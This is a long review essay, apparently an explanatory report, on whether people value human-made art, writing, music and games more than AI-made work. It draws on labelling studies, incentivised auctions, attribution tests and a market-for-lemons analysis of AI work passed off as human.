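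The AI label was assigned at random, so the label caused the *a* points. But readers judged authenticity themselves, and those who enjoy a story for some other reason may also call it authentic, moving and hard to write. In that case *b* will be positive even if authenticity does not make a story more enjoyable.

In their writing experiments, Raj and his colleagues concluded that authenticity best explained the penalty for the AI label, because it mediated that penalty every time they measured it. But in one experiment, ratings of profundity, emotion, meaningfulness, effort or how much the story was worth each accounted for the whole penalty equally well. A story's worth is surely more a result of how good people think it is than a cause. When almost any favourable opinion can explain the penalty, the analysis gives little reason to pick one. To learn whether authenticity matters, a researcher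 would have to vary it at random while keeping the label the same.

### Testing the four reasons

If people valued human authorship only as evidence of quality, better information about what AI can do should shrink the penalty. Raj and his colleagues tested this with 1,526 people, some of whom first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities. The penalty stayed about the same, although the article on emotion had raised people's opinion of AI's emotional abilities in a pre-test. In another experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories by human writers. They rated the stories about 0.39 points less appealing when they thought AI had written them, even though they could read the whole text and judge its quality for themselves.

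Both results count against the idea that the label matters only as a hint about quality. They do not rule it out, because readers may be unsure of their own taste and a single article may not undo a long-held assumption. AI systems have improved greatly since these experiments ended in June 2024, so any penalty based on quality should be smaller now.

There is more evidence for effort, though much of it is correlational. In the last of Horton and colleagues' experiments, the AI label reduced the estimated time a painting took by 77% and its estimated value by 62%. Bellaiche and colleagues asked participants how much effort they thought each picture had taken. For each extra point of perceived effort, liking rose by 0.11 points under the AI label and by 0.23 under the human label. Estimates of worth rose with perceived effort about equally under both labels. These figures do not quite support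 the researchers' suggestion that people may use effort to judge quality only when a human made the work. Participants who saw the same moderate amount of effort in both kinds of picture tended to like the AI ones slightly more.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also varied the machine's effort. They told 60 students about SuperPainter, an invented AI system that needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture and had cost a company 500 million yuan and four years to develop. The students then rated pictures credited to human artists, ordinary AI or SuperPainter, and gave more favourable ratings when they perceived more effort. But a slow and expensive machine also sounds like a better machine, so someone who cared only about quality could respond in the same way as someone who valued effort for itself. A fairer test would describe a system that takes 40 minutes because its code is inefficient.

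The awe studies fit best with the idea that people value a connection to a maker who meant something. If that is right, an AI label should hurt personal and expressive work most, but the writing experiments found no reliable sign of this. Perhaps a made-up narrator who says "I" does not bring readers any closer to the author. It is also hard to see how readers could feel connected to an anonymous participant in an earlier study. They may care that somebody meant the words without caring who it was. If so, their connection to the maker is much less personal than a parent's connection to a child who made a drawing.

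Exclusivity plays little part in most labelling experiments, because participants aren't told how many copies exist. Horton and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to testing its effect. It presented two images as oil paintings for sale at a private gallery, each with its own identification number and dimensions. Participants still thought the paintings were worth less money when they believed an AI program had made them. The ease of copying digital files therefore can't be the only reason for the low price of AI art. Participants could still have reasoned that the AI program could soon make many more paintings.

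### Threat, attitudes and morality

People might also mark AI work down for reasons unrelated to how they value effort. *Defending humankind*, by Millet and colleagues (2023), argues that AI art threatens the belief that humans are special. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, an AI label made works seem less creative and less awe-inspiring. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) reports that in the third experiment the whole difference came from people who strongly believed that only humans can be creative.

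But the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random. Someone who thinks that creativity requires a mind might find AI art less creative because of that belief, without feeling threatened. Studies that examined the threat more directly had conflicting results. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that a sense of existential threat from AI increased the penalty among 120 participants. Raj and his colleagues measured how much AI threatened readers' sense of identity in two experiments with about 900 people each, and this threat did not explain the penalty in either.

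Dislike of AI probably accounts for some, but not all, of the human premium. The Chinese students who thought better of AI marked its pictures down less, and Bellaiche and colleagues found a similar pattern for profundity and worth. But Horton and colleagues found that the penalty remained after they allowed for people's opinions of AI. The part due to dislike could fade if AI became more popular, even if people valued human effort as much as ever.

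Moral objections to AI art appear to be separate from taste. In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, the psychologist Ionela Bara describes three experiments with 100 participants each. In the first, people looked at AI landscapes and portraits in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half also read a short explanation of how such a system learns from many pictures and their descriptions, including artists' names. Those who read it judged making such pictures less morally acceptable, especially for money or acclaim, but found the pictures just as attractive. In the second, news that some of the pictures had sold or won praise did not soften the moral judgement of people who knew how AI made them.

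In a third experiment, Bara's team tested for a gut reaction by asking people to quickly pair AI and human pictures with words such as "good" and "bad". They found no strong automatic preference for either kind. Bellaiche and colleagues tested how well their participants could override a tempting wrong answer. People who did well showed a slightly smaller human premium in their ratings of beauty, but not of liking, profundity or worth. The premium therefore looks more like an opinion than a reflex, which suggests that arguments and experience could change it.

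### When people and machines work together

Most pictures that people make with AI involve at least some human choices. De Rooij complained to Dolan that many experiments present AI as an autonomous artist, whereas real artists usually treat it as a material to work with. Horton and colleagues' label, for example, described a program that paints "entirely of its own accord". If people react badly to the idea of a machine replacing an artist, experiments with such labels will overstate how much people dislike pictures that an artist made with AI.

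In their sixth experiment, Horton and colleagues showed 527 Americans a painting described as a collaboration between a human artist and an AI program. Participants valued it more than a painting credited to AI alone and less than one credited to a human alone. They attributed 54% of the labour to the artist if they had just seen an AI painting, but only 37% if they had just seen a human one.

When readers believed that a person had written the prize-winning stories with the help of AI, the stories lost 0.39 points of appeal, the same as when readers believed that AI had written them alone. If appeal depended only on the amount of human effort, the joint work should have lost less. Readers may have suspected that the person did very little, or thought worse of someone who took a short cut. People who use AI at work seem to fear being judged for taking a short cut. FIU News' *Artists and writers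 are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of employees hid their use of AI tools, often because they worried about seeming to cut corners.

Showing the process may reduce bias more than describing it. Bellaiche and colleagues discuss a 2018 experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which people who watched robots make art were less biased against it. The visible effort may explain this, but the robots also looked somewhat human, and watching a machine hold a brush is interesting in itself. In the writing experiments, a written description that made the AI seem human did not reliably help, so the visible effort may have mattered more than the robots' resemblance to people.

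### Human work beside AI work

The most hopeful result for human artists also comes from Horton and colleagues. In their third experiment, everyone saw the same two paintings in the same order, but the labels varied. When the second painting had a human label, participants rated it more highly if the first was labelled as AI-made than if both had human labels. The researchers repeated the test with 789 people, asking directly about creativity, and then with a representative sample of 709 Americans and a wider range of pictures. Both times, participants judged the same human-labelled painting more creative after an AI-labelled one.

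This contrast effect could matter a lot if AI pictures become so common that people nearly always see human work beside them. It also changes how we should read experiments where every participant sees both labels, because part of the gap may come from the contrast raising ratings of human-labelled work rather than lowering ratings of AI-labelled work.

Still, the effect may only reflect how people use rating scales. Someone who has just given an AI painting a four may give the human one a five to mark the difference, without enjoying it any more than they otherwise would. The comparison also lasted only a few minutes and involved only two pictures. After years of seeing thousands of AI images a week, people might stop comparing the two kinds, or might come to expect human painters to do everything machines can.

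### What participants may have been thinking

Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Anyone who sees thirty pictures marked "human" or "AI" can guess what the experiment is about, and many people know they are supposed to prefer human art. This is less likely to affect the results when each person sees only one label, and a penalty for AI work still appears in those experiments. Disbelief could have the opposite effect. Bellaiche and colleagues checked that people had read each label, but not whether they believed it, and participants who thought a "human" picture looked machine-made would have made the premium for human art seem smaller than it is.

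Most participants also came from online panels, where de Rooij found the bias to be strongest. The bias also appeared among the museum visitors and the people in the office lobby, but they mostly judged serious pictures of suffering rather than the kind of pictures people use to decorate their homes.

The figures for money need the most caution. Bellaiche and colleagues asked how much a picture would be worth on a scale from nothing to "quite a lot", so participants may have guessed what other people would pay. Horton and colleagues asked what participants themselves would pay, but first told them that the gallery's paintings usually sold for $50 to $220. Nobody had to buy a painting, and people may offer quite different amounts when they have to pay.

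Besides what it implies about effort, meaning and scarcity, the label "made by AI" could by the mid-2020s also suggest that a company had trained its system on artists' work without permission, or that an illustrator had lost a commission. Scientific American notes that more than 6,000 artists protested against a 2025 sale of AI art at Christie's over the use of copyrighted images, and that more than half of the British novelists in one survey thought AI could end their careers. Someone who marks down AI pictures out of sympathy with illustrators cares about fairness, much like the people who thought a labourer deserved more than the person with the idea. Researchers could separate these associations by adding a sentence to the label, for example that the system had learned only from pictures whose makers had agreed and been paid.

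## Experiments in which people pay

Horton and colleagues asked people what they would pay for a painting, but nobody had to buy one. Economists distrust such answers because people don't have to act on them. Someone who thinks artists deserve support can name a generous price for a human-made picture and keep the money. Ratings are also hard to interpret because a point on a scale has no fixed worth. A story that loses 0.39 points of appeal might lose one reader in a hundred or one in three. Economists therefore prefer incentivised experiments, in which answers have real consequences, such as having to buy the picture.

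### A price question that rewards honesty

If buyers had to pay whatever price they named for a game, they would name less than it was worth to them. Experimenters usually avoid this with a random price draw, a method that the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964 and that Imas and Madarász used to sell their T-shirts. Buyers state the most they would pay, and if the drawn price is below that maximum, they pay the drawn price. The maximum therefore affects whether they get the good but not how much it costs.

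Suppose that a minute of play is worth 40 cents to a buyer and that every price from 0 to 100 cents is equally likely. A buyer who states a maximum of *b* cents can expect to gain

(40*b* − *b*²/2) / 100

cents, which is greatest when *b* is 40. An honest buyer gains 8 cents on average. Someone who says 60 will sometimes pay 50 cents or more for something worth 40, and gains only 6 cents on average. Someone who says 20 misses some bargains and also gains 6 cents.

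Small exaggerations cost almost nothing, however. Saying 45 instead of 40 lowers the expected gain by an eighth of a cent. Buyers can therefore still make a gesture in favour of human makers cheaply, which makes it more informative if they don't.

Some experimenters use a second-price auction instead. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders again do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

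### Computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in computer games. Across three studies, 1,025 American participants made or priced more than 1,600 games.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one resembling Tetris, and sent three messages to a coding agent, which rewrote the game after each one. The agent ran on Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic. For the AI-designed games, another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, wrote a single message to the same agent after being told to make the basic game "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play". Unlike the human designers, Sonnet could not try the game out and improve it.

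The same participants then became consumers. They tried somebody else's game and the basic game it built on, and stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. The human designer received that amount as a bonus. Some consumers, chosen at random, learned whether a person or an AI had designed each game.

Conlon and Schwardmann then hired 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and content creators, to design games in the same way. Finally, 549 new consumers priced and rated games by amateurs, professionals and the AI.

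Consumers preferred the AI's games. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. The professionals did better than the amateurs, but the new consumers still offered 0.16 standard deviations less for the professionals' games than for the AI's. They also rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. The AI's lead extended to the most highly valued games.

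Before they saw the AI's work, amateur designers predicted that consumers would pay 9 cents less for its game than for their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing the game. The AI may simply have offered more ideas, since its message averaged 235 words, while professionals wrote 89 words per game and amateurs 60. Designers who had watched the AI later made games that consumers rated as more fun and creative, but these games still fetched less than the AI's.

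To measure the human premium separately from the quality of the games, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the AI's lead among consumers who did not know who designed the games with its lead among those who did. The lead was 6.8 cents without the information and 6.0 cents with it, so the estimated human premium is 0.8 cents. If the information had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about four times in five (p = 0.79).

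That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the premium of about −5 to +7 cents. Seven cents is about as much as the AI's lead when consumers did not know the designer. It is also nearly a fifth of the average price of a human-designed game, slightly more than the 17% premium that Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer reported for handmade goods. The result is therefore compatible with a moderate premium, but not with one as large as ratings of AI pictures suggested. In Bellaiche and colleagues' experiment, the human label raised a picture's estimated worth by 0.61 standard deviations, whereas 7 cents is about 0.2 standard deviations of the prices in the game market.

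In the amateurs' own market, the estimate is slightly more favourable to human makers. The information reduced the AI's lead there from 11.8 to 7.5 cents, a human premium of about 4 cents with an interval from −4 to +13. These consumers had just designed games themselves, so they knew what the work involved and might have felt some solidarity with the designers, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that they did.

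The new consumers showed no sign of paying a premium, even when Conlon and Schwardmann pointed out that the human designer would receive whatever amount they named. Naming 5 cents more would have given the designer 5 cents at an expected cost to the consumer of about an eighth of a cent. Few people would work this out, but anyone who wanted to be generous could easily have named a higher amount. Concern for fairness to makers may explain part of the bias against AI pictures, but it did not noticeably raise the amounts consumers named for these games.

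Consumers who weren't told who had designed the games couldn't tell AI-designed games from human-designed ones. On average, they put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59% for AI games and 58% for human games. Inattention can't explain the result, because consumers who were told remembered the designer correctly for 93% of games.

The human label is the weakest part of the experiment. Consumers learned that a human-designed game came from "another participant who worked with an AI", and the AI had written all the code. The experiment therefore compares an AI directed by a person with an AI working alone. Raj and his colleagues found that readers marked down stories written with AI help as much as stories by AI alone. People who want wholly human work could dislike both kinds of game equally, and the experiment would then show no premium for the human-designed ones. This probably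 isn't the full explanation, because Horton and colleagues found that people valued a painting made by a person and an AI together more than one by an AI alone. The comparison is realistic, since many people now work by directing AI agents, but it provides little evidence of what people would pay for a game written by hand.

### The end of a short story

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared a wholly human author with a wholly artificial one. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans, who read a short biography of the acclaimed author Jason Brown and then part of a story that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written in his style. The researchers told half the participants that GPT-4 had written the story and left the rest to assume that Brown had.

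In the story, a student uses AI to find ideas for a fiction assignment, and her professor thinks about his own unfinished novel. Abel and Johnson interrupted the story just as the professor began to answer her email. To read the ending, participants could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or spend up to six minutes copying out text. They stated the most money and the most time they would give, and a random draw then selected either money or work and set the amount required.

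Readers who knew GPT-4 was involved rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest falls in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. They offered almost the same amount of money and work to finish it. The average offers of money differed by 0.2 cents, about 1%, and those of work by two to three seconds. They spent about as long reading as the others but were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember a detail of the story afterwards.

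When Abel and Johnson asked readers whether a different author would have changed their offer, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing and 1.5% said more for AI writing. In a Stuff article for a general audience (2025), Abel and Johnson described this as almost 40% who would have paid less for the same story by AI. The usual reasons were that human writing means more (81%) and that writers need a living (64%). Among people who said they valued human writing more, those told the story was by AI rated it half a standard deviation lower than those told it was by Brown, but offered about the same amount. Abel and Johnson concluded that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are", as quoted in Porter's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025).

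That conclusion is a little too strong. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. If the AI label had lowered offers at the same rate, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in the ratings would have lowered the average offer by only 1.3 cents. The margin of error was about 2 cents, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small. For those who said they preferred human writing, the same calculation gives a larger drop of about 2.4 cents, but that group had only about 240 people and a wider margin of error.

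The same calculation applies to the computer games. Consumers offered about 15 cents more for each standard deviation of rated quality. If a label lowered ratings by as much as in the story experiment, it should lower offers by about 4 cents, which is within the confidence interval. So neither experiment shows that the maker has no effect on what people pay, but both show that a bias in ratings need not change offers by much. Abel and Johnson can rule out a fall in offers of more than 0.18 standard deviations.

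The timing of the question may also have hidden some of the premium, because readers halfway through a story want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. They might be more selective when choosing what to start, so an AI label might put off many people choosing a book but very few who have read the first chapter. *Explaining Consumer Preferences for AI- and Human-Authored Books*, an experiment with about 1,500 American adults, found a consistent preference against AI-written books in every genre it covered, and perceived author effort was among the possible explanations.

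Another complication is that the story is about AI and writing, which may be one of the few subjects for which an AI author seems interesting in itself. Hardly anyone gave curiosity about AI as a reason to pay more, but readers who knew about GPT-4 were more likely to expect the professor to use AI and be happy with the result. They may have wanted to see how an AI would end such a story. Abel and Johnson also point out that their participants chose in private, whereas some buyers may pay extra for human work so that others can see them do it.

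### Evidence for a premium

The clearest contrary result comes from *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), which reports three studies with German-speaking listeners. In the first, which began in 2018, most of the 2,000 respondents did not object to AI music. In the second, in 2024, 425 people heard electronic dance music, and those who knew AI had made it rated it no lower.

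The third study, also in 2024, had 1,248 regular listeners to pop and electronic dance music. Friedrichsen and her colleagues varied whether a human or AI had made each song and whether listeners were told. Listeners generally couldn't tell AI songs from human ones. When they weren't told, they slightly preferred the AI songs and valued them as highly as the human ones. When they knew that AI had composed a song, they were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. In an article for ProMarket, the three economists add that pop listeners account for most of this effect.

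The finding matters because the information lowered willingness to pay as well as ratings. But the article describes willingness to pay only as "a second measure of preference", so it is unclear whether listeners had to spend their own money. If they did not, the result is closer to the earlier labelling experiments than to the sale of games. People can also overstate what they would pay for music. In Interspace Music's *Nordic Digital Music Survey 2026*, which involved no real payment, 54% of respondents said they would prefer a streaming subscription with only human-made music, but just 21% said they would pay more for it.

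Exclusivity may also create a premium. Imas, who had tested the pleasure of owning what others cannot have, later ran an experiment on AI art with Mandel. According to a summary of Imas's essay *What Will Be Scarce?* (2026), exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-generated art by 21%. At those rates, a buyer who valued a human picture and an AI picture at $10 each in an open edition would pay $14.40 and $12.10 for them in an exclusive one, or 19% more for the human picture.

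Imas takes the result to mean that AI involvement undermines exclusivity. This could happen, for example, if buyers expect the machine to produce another picture much like the first, so that owning this one does little to keep others from having something similar. In Imas and Madarász's model, general dislike of AI art would not be enough to explain the result, because if everyone wanted AI pictures half as much, exclusivity would add half as many dollars but the same percentage. The 21% also suggests that people will pay more for a machine-made object when few can have it, as we would expect if they value exclusivity and not only human work. But the summary gives no sample size or margin of error, so these figures deserve much less weight than those for the games.

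### Auctions of prints, mugs and drawings

Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, planned a laboratory auction of pictures that the winners could take home, whereas buyers of a game or a story's ending have nothing to keep. They first selected human and AI pictures that people could not tell apart, then planned to invite 240 bidders across 12 sessions. The subtitle of their 2025 working paper, *No silver lining*, describes consumers as indifferent between human and AI production.

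A finding of indifference in an experiment of this size does not rule out a premium large enough to matter. The experiment was planned with 60 people per treatment, and bids had a standard deviation of £2.33. Comparing two groups of that size would usually detect a premium of £1.20 but would miss one of £0.60 more than half the time.

The three economists then joined Timo Heinrich of Hamburg University of Technology for a larger test in Britain. *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes their plan to recruit 1,068 people, each with £12 to spend. Some would bid for small art prints and others for mugs with a haiku on them. Each person would bid in ten second-price auctions in groups of four, and one auction, drawn at random, would count.

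The plan avoids several weaknesses of earlier experiments. The human and AI items really are the work of their stated makers, so the economists don't have to deceive anyone. They match the items by how much other people say they would pay without knowing the source. Each bidder sees only human items or only AI items, so nobody can compare the two directly. The groups are large enough to give a good chance of detecting a premium of about 60 pence. In their analysis plan, the economists predicted lower bids for AI work in both the print and mug auctions.

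The resulting working paper came out in July 2026. Hamburg University of Technology's announcement gives the title as *A Silver Lining?*. The title hints at a better result for human makers than the first auction produced, but it is not enough to establish a premium or to show whether one applies to prints, mugs or both.

For *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned charcoal drawings of animals, simple company logos and watercolour landscapes from people, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make new versions of them. Participants rated the creativity of the human and AI versions and bid for them in an auction. They consistently rated the AI versions as more creative, but bid more for them only when they were landscapes.

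If the bidders did not know who had made each drawing, their bids reflect its quality and cannot measure a premium for human work. If they did know, any premium was too small to outweigh the appeal of the AI landscapes. Either way, ratings and bids differed here too, this time to the disadvantage of AI, since people who thought a machine's charcoal animal more creative did not reliably offer more for it. A gap between ratings and payments therefore does not prove that people are hypocritical about AI, because creativity is only one reason people want to own a picture.

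### Why the results might differ

Real payment may explain the difference. The experiments with the story and the games involved real money and showed no clear premium, and the first print auction seems to fit. But money alone does not make people ignore labels. In White and Ponce de Leon's experiment in an office lobby, people were less likely to donate to charity when they believed that AI had painted the picture. The donations did not go to the maker, though, so they did not measure the value of the painting.

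The kind of good may matter more. Pop fans often follow a singer's life and hear the songs as part of it, while few people know who designed the simple game on their phone. That would also explain why the AI label hurt pop more than electronic dance music, whose listeners are used to anonymous producers and machine-made sounds. This fits the idea that people value a connection to a maker who meant something by the work. The story experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, though. Its readers were given a named author with a biography, a more personal connection than most labelling experiments offer, but they paid no more.

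In the experiments so far, listeners were willing to pay less to hear a song again if it was by AI, but bidders appear to have been indifferent between human and AI prints. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people cared about the maker only when they could keep the object. For things people keep, the maker may affect the price only when something else is present, such as exclusivity or personal meaning. In the handmade-goods experiments, the preference for handmade was strongest for gifts to loved ones, and none of the AI experiments asked people to buy a present. A mug with a poem on it is closer to a keepsake than a minute of play is, but the poem was written by a stranger.

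Side-by-side comparison does not explain the differences either. Horton and colleagues found that people judge AI pictures more harshly when they see both labels, so a premium for human work should appear mainly in experiments that allow comparison. About two-thirds of the consumers who knew who had designed their games saw both human and AI designs, yet they showed no clear premium. The story's readers, who saw only one label, also showed none.

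The timing of the research doesn't seem to matter much either. AI improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, and people became more used to it, but the song and story experiments both date from 2024 and had different results.

Another possibility is that people use effort and human authorship mainly as clues to quality, and stop needing them once they have tried the product. That would fit the results for games and stories, because consumers had played each game before they priced it and readers had read half the story. But listeners had also heard the songs before pricing them, and they still offered less when they knew a song was by AI.

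Sample size may account for more of the disagreement than any of these. If people will pay 10% more for human work, the difference would be less than 2 cents in the story experiment and less than 4 cents in the game market, both within the margin of error. The song experiment had nearly twice as many participants as the story experiment, so it could have detected an effect that the story experiment missed. A small premium that varies with the kind of good would fit all the results reasonably well, but a premium of 50% would not, at least for short entertainment by people the buyer doesn't know.

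Researchers could sell the same kind of object under several conditions, with enough buyers in each. They could vary whether buyers hear a song once or keep a signed recording, whether they have met the musician, and whether the number of copies is limited. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that familiarity between makers and buyers might bring out a preference that a label does not.

### How large a premium human makers would need

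Friedrichsen and colleagues think clear labels might protect musicians' income, because listeners who know what they are hearing could choose to pay human musicians. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, see little hope in marketing products as human-made, since neither the label nor the news that a person would be paid raised the price of a game.

A premium does not settle this, because a human maker also has higher costs to cover. In the game market, a premium of 7 cents, at the top of the plausible range, would do little more than offset the AI's advantage in quality, leaving nothing to pay for the designer's time. Abel and Johnson note in their article in Stuff that AI writing can be "orders of magnitude cheaper to produce" than human writing. If a publisher can sell an AI story for a tenth of the price of a human one, a reader who would pay 20% more for the human story will still buy the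 AI one, unless the two differ in some other way the reader cares about.

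## What people believe when nobody says who made the work

A premium for human work helps human makers only if buyers can tell which works humans made. The consumers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study could not tell who had designed a game unless someone told them, and most pictures, songs and poems reach people without a label they can trust. People then have to guess, and the premium goes to the works they believe are human-made.

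### Favourite pictures

In autumn 2024, a blogger showed readers 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI, and asked which ones a human had made. The blogger chose well-regarded human works, from fifteenth-century panels to digital illustrations, and left out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, the median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

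In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used answers from all 11,123 participants to study how guesses about who made a picture relate to taste. Participants named their favourite picture near the end of the test, and 9,152 of them had also guessed who made it. They credited their favourite to a human 76.6% of the time, while other participants credited the same pictures to humans 54.6% of the time.

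Chen and colleagues found that participants called a picture human-made 22.1 percentage points more often when it was their favourite, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points that allows for the choice of pictures. This result accounts for the fact that some people call more pictures human-made than others do, and that some pictures look more human-made than others, using a method called fixed effects. Suppose that 50% of participants call a certain seascape human-made, and that Dana calls pictures human-made 10 points more often than average. We would expect people like Dana to call the seascape human-made about 60% of the time. If they do so 80% of the time when it is their favourite, that is 20 points more than expected.

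The gap was positive for all 50 pictures, and almost the same for AI favourites (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4). It appeared even for pictures that nearly everyone thought were artificial. Among participants whose favourite was *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture of a ruined gateway, 22% thought that a human had made it, compared with 9% of other participants. A gap of 19 to 20 points remained when Chen and colleagues compared favourites only with pictures that the same people tended to call human, so the gap probably doesn't arise only because people call every picture in a style they love human.

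People who relied on spotting mistakes such as extra fingers still showed a gap of 23.4 points. The gap was only 7.4 points among the 63 people who described AI art as their job or greatest passion. Experience with image generators may weaken the habit, but this group was small. Liking a picture was a poor guide to who had made it, because AI had made 55.6% of the favourites, slightly more than its share of the test.

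People who disliked AI art also had AI favourites that they took for human work.

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Share of AI favourites believed human-made | Had an AI favourite and believed it human-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 34% |

The figures in the last column run from 33.5% to 40.8% before rounding. They vary so little because the most negative participants chose AI pictures less often but more often mistook the ones they chose for human work. This was partly because those pictures fooled other people too. But even when the favourite was the same AI picture, the most negative participants were 8.9 percentage points more likely than the most positive to think a human had made it. They still scored slightly higher on the test overall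 (63.9% against 60.3%).

This doesn't make them hypocrites. Astral Codex Ten suggests that they may be tired of bad AI pictures in a familiar style, which the test mostly left out. Someone who objects to AI art because nobody meant anything by it can also, without contradicting themselves, love a picture if they think somebody meant something by it.

The participants were readers of one blog who chose to take the test, and the pictures were deliberately difficult, so the percentages may not hold for the public or for ordinary AI images. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz cites the writer Max Read's objection that the test measures reactions to image files without context, which are different from reactions to art. This is a good objection for a Basquiat canvas, but it matters less for digital illustration, which most people see only as an image file.

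### Poems that readers rated first

Participants in the picture test chose a favourite after making all their guesses, so the guesses could have influenced the choice. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed a poetry experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), in which readers rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Five of the ten poems were by poets such as Chaucer, Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, and ChatGPT had written the rest in the style of other poets. Porter and Machery told some of their 696 participants that poets had written the poems, told others that AI had, and left the remaining 230 to guess.

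These 230 readers guessed right 47.3% of the time. They said humans had written 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones. They also rated the AI poems higher, at an average of 5.30 against 4.18 on a seven-point scale. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a human had written a poem for each extra point they gave it, and this figure was nearly the same for AI and human poems.

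Porter and Machery suggested that readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and that they took this preference as a sign of a human author. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts that explanation of the preference but denies that the poems were indistinguishable from human ones. In Porter and Machery's full collection of 100 poems, nearly all of ChatGPT's were in simple rhymed stanzas. Davis found that a rule based on little more than verse form classified about 88% of the poems correctly, and thinks readers would have done very well if they had first seen a few examples of each kind. The AI poems came from ChatGPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time, and poems by later models may be harder to identify. Still, readers made mistakes partly because they didn't know what AI poetry was like, which people can learn.

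### Four explanations

Chen and colleagues discuss four reasons why people might credit the works they like to humans. One is that people may enjoy a picture more when they suspect that a person painted it, just as a human label raises ratings in labelling experiments. If so, the gap should be largest among people who dislike AI art, and it was, at 24.8 points among the most negative participants and 16.6 among the most positive. In the poetry experiment, readers rated poems 0.89 points higher when they guessed that a human had written them. Telling other readers that a poet rather than AI had written the poems raised ratings by 0.81 points, though that label also named a well-known poet.

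People may also treat their liking for a work as evidence that a human made it. Some participants gave reasons of this kind, such as "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". Such reasoning would explain why the gap remained fairly large among people who admire AI art. But only 1.7% of the explanations people gave for their guesses about pictures contained words such as "beautiful" or "soul", while 13.9% mentioned technical clues such as hands or errors.

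*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports an experiment with pairs of texts. Participants usually found the AI text easier to read, but assumed that the more readable text was written by a human. Those who received feedback partly unlearned this assumption. Finding a text easy to read isn't the same as liking it, but the result suggests that people can correct a mistaken assumption about who wrote a text once they learn that it is wrong.

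Alternatively, some other impression may raise both liking and the belief in a human maker. A viewer who senses a deliberate choice in a composition may enjoy the picture more and also infer that a person painted it. Recognising famous paintings cannot explain these results, because the gap was 22.6 points among people who had seen none of the pictures before. A sense of intention still could, since AI pictures can also give that impression.

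Finally, people may want their answers to be consistent. A reader who has just praised a poem may be reluctant to credit it to a machine. In an earlier experiment, Chamberlain and colleagues had 65 people rate images and guess their source, and found the same link between the two whichever task came first. That result would appear if people wanted to be consistent, but also if belief and liking influenced each other.

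The data cannot fully separate these explanations, because nobody changed how much participants liked a work while keeping the work the same. To separate them, Chen and colleagues suggest giving people an unrelated source of pleasure, such as music, and reminding half of them that it might be affecting their mood. If people use pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a work and guessing that a human made it. If believing that a human made the work raises liking, the reminder should make little difference.

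If believing that a person made a work leads people to like it more, they care about human authorship and would enjoy a favourite less if they learned that AI made it. But someone who takes quality as a sign of a human maker may not care who made the work. Believing that a favourite is human-made therefore doesn't by itself show that someone values human work for its own sake.

### The market for lemons

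If buyers pay more for human work but can't recognise it, sellers can profit by passing off AI work as human. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars find this price too low and stop selling, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale.

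*EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion* (De Cooman, 2025) applies the argument to art. A lemon in this market is a picture with the wrong origin, however good it looks. *Salvator Mundi* sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a copy by a student of Leonardo da Vinci, and for $450.3 million in 2017 as Leonardo's own work. Sellers of AI pictures have a second reason not to disclose how they made them, because they may lose copyright if they do. In 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to protect the AI images in a comic book on the grounds that the user had too little control over them.

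Suppose that buyers value a human picture at $100 and an AI picture at $40 but cannot tell them apart. A hundred painters offer one picture each. Half of them need at least $85 to carry on, and the other half need $75. Dishonest sellers offer another 50 pictures that AI made. Buyers who know these numbers will pay the average value,

(100 × $100 + 50 × $40) / 150 = $80,

so the painters who need $85 give up. That leaves 50 human pictures and 50 AI ones, with an average value of $70. The remaining painters then leave too, and buyers can get only AI pictures, which they value at $40. All the painters could have carried on if buyers had recognised their work and paid $100 for it.

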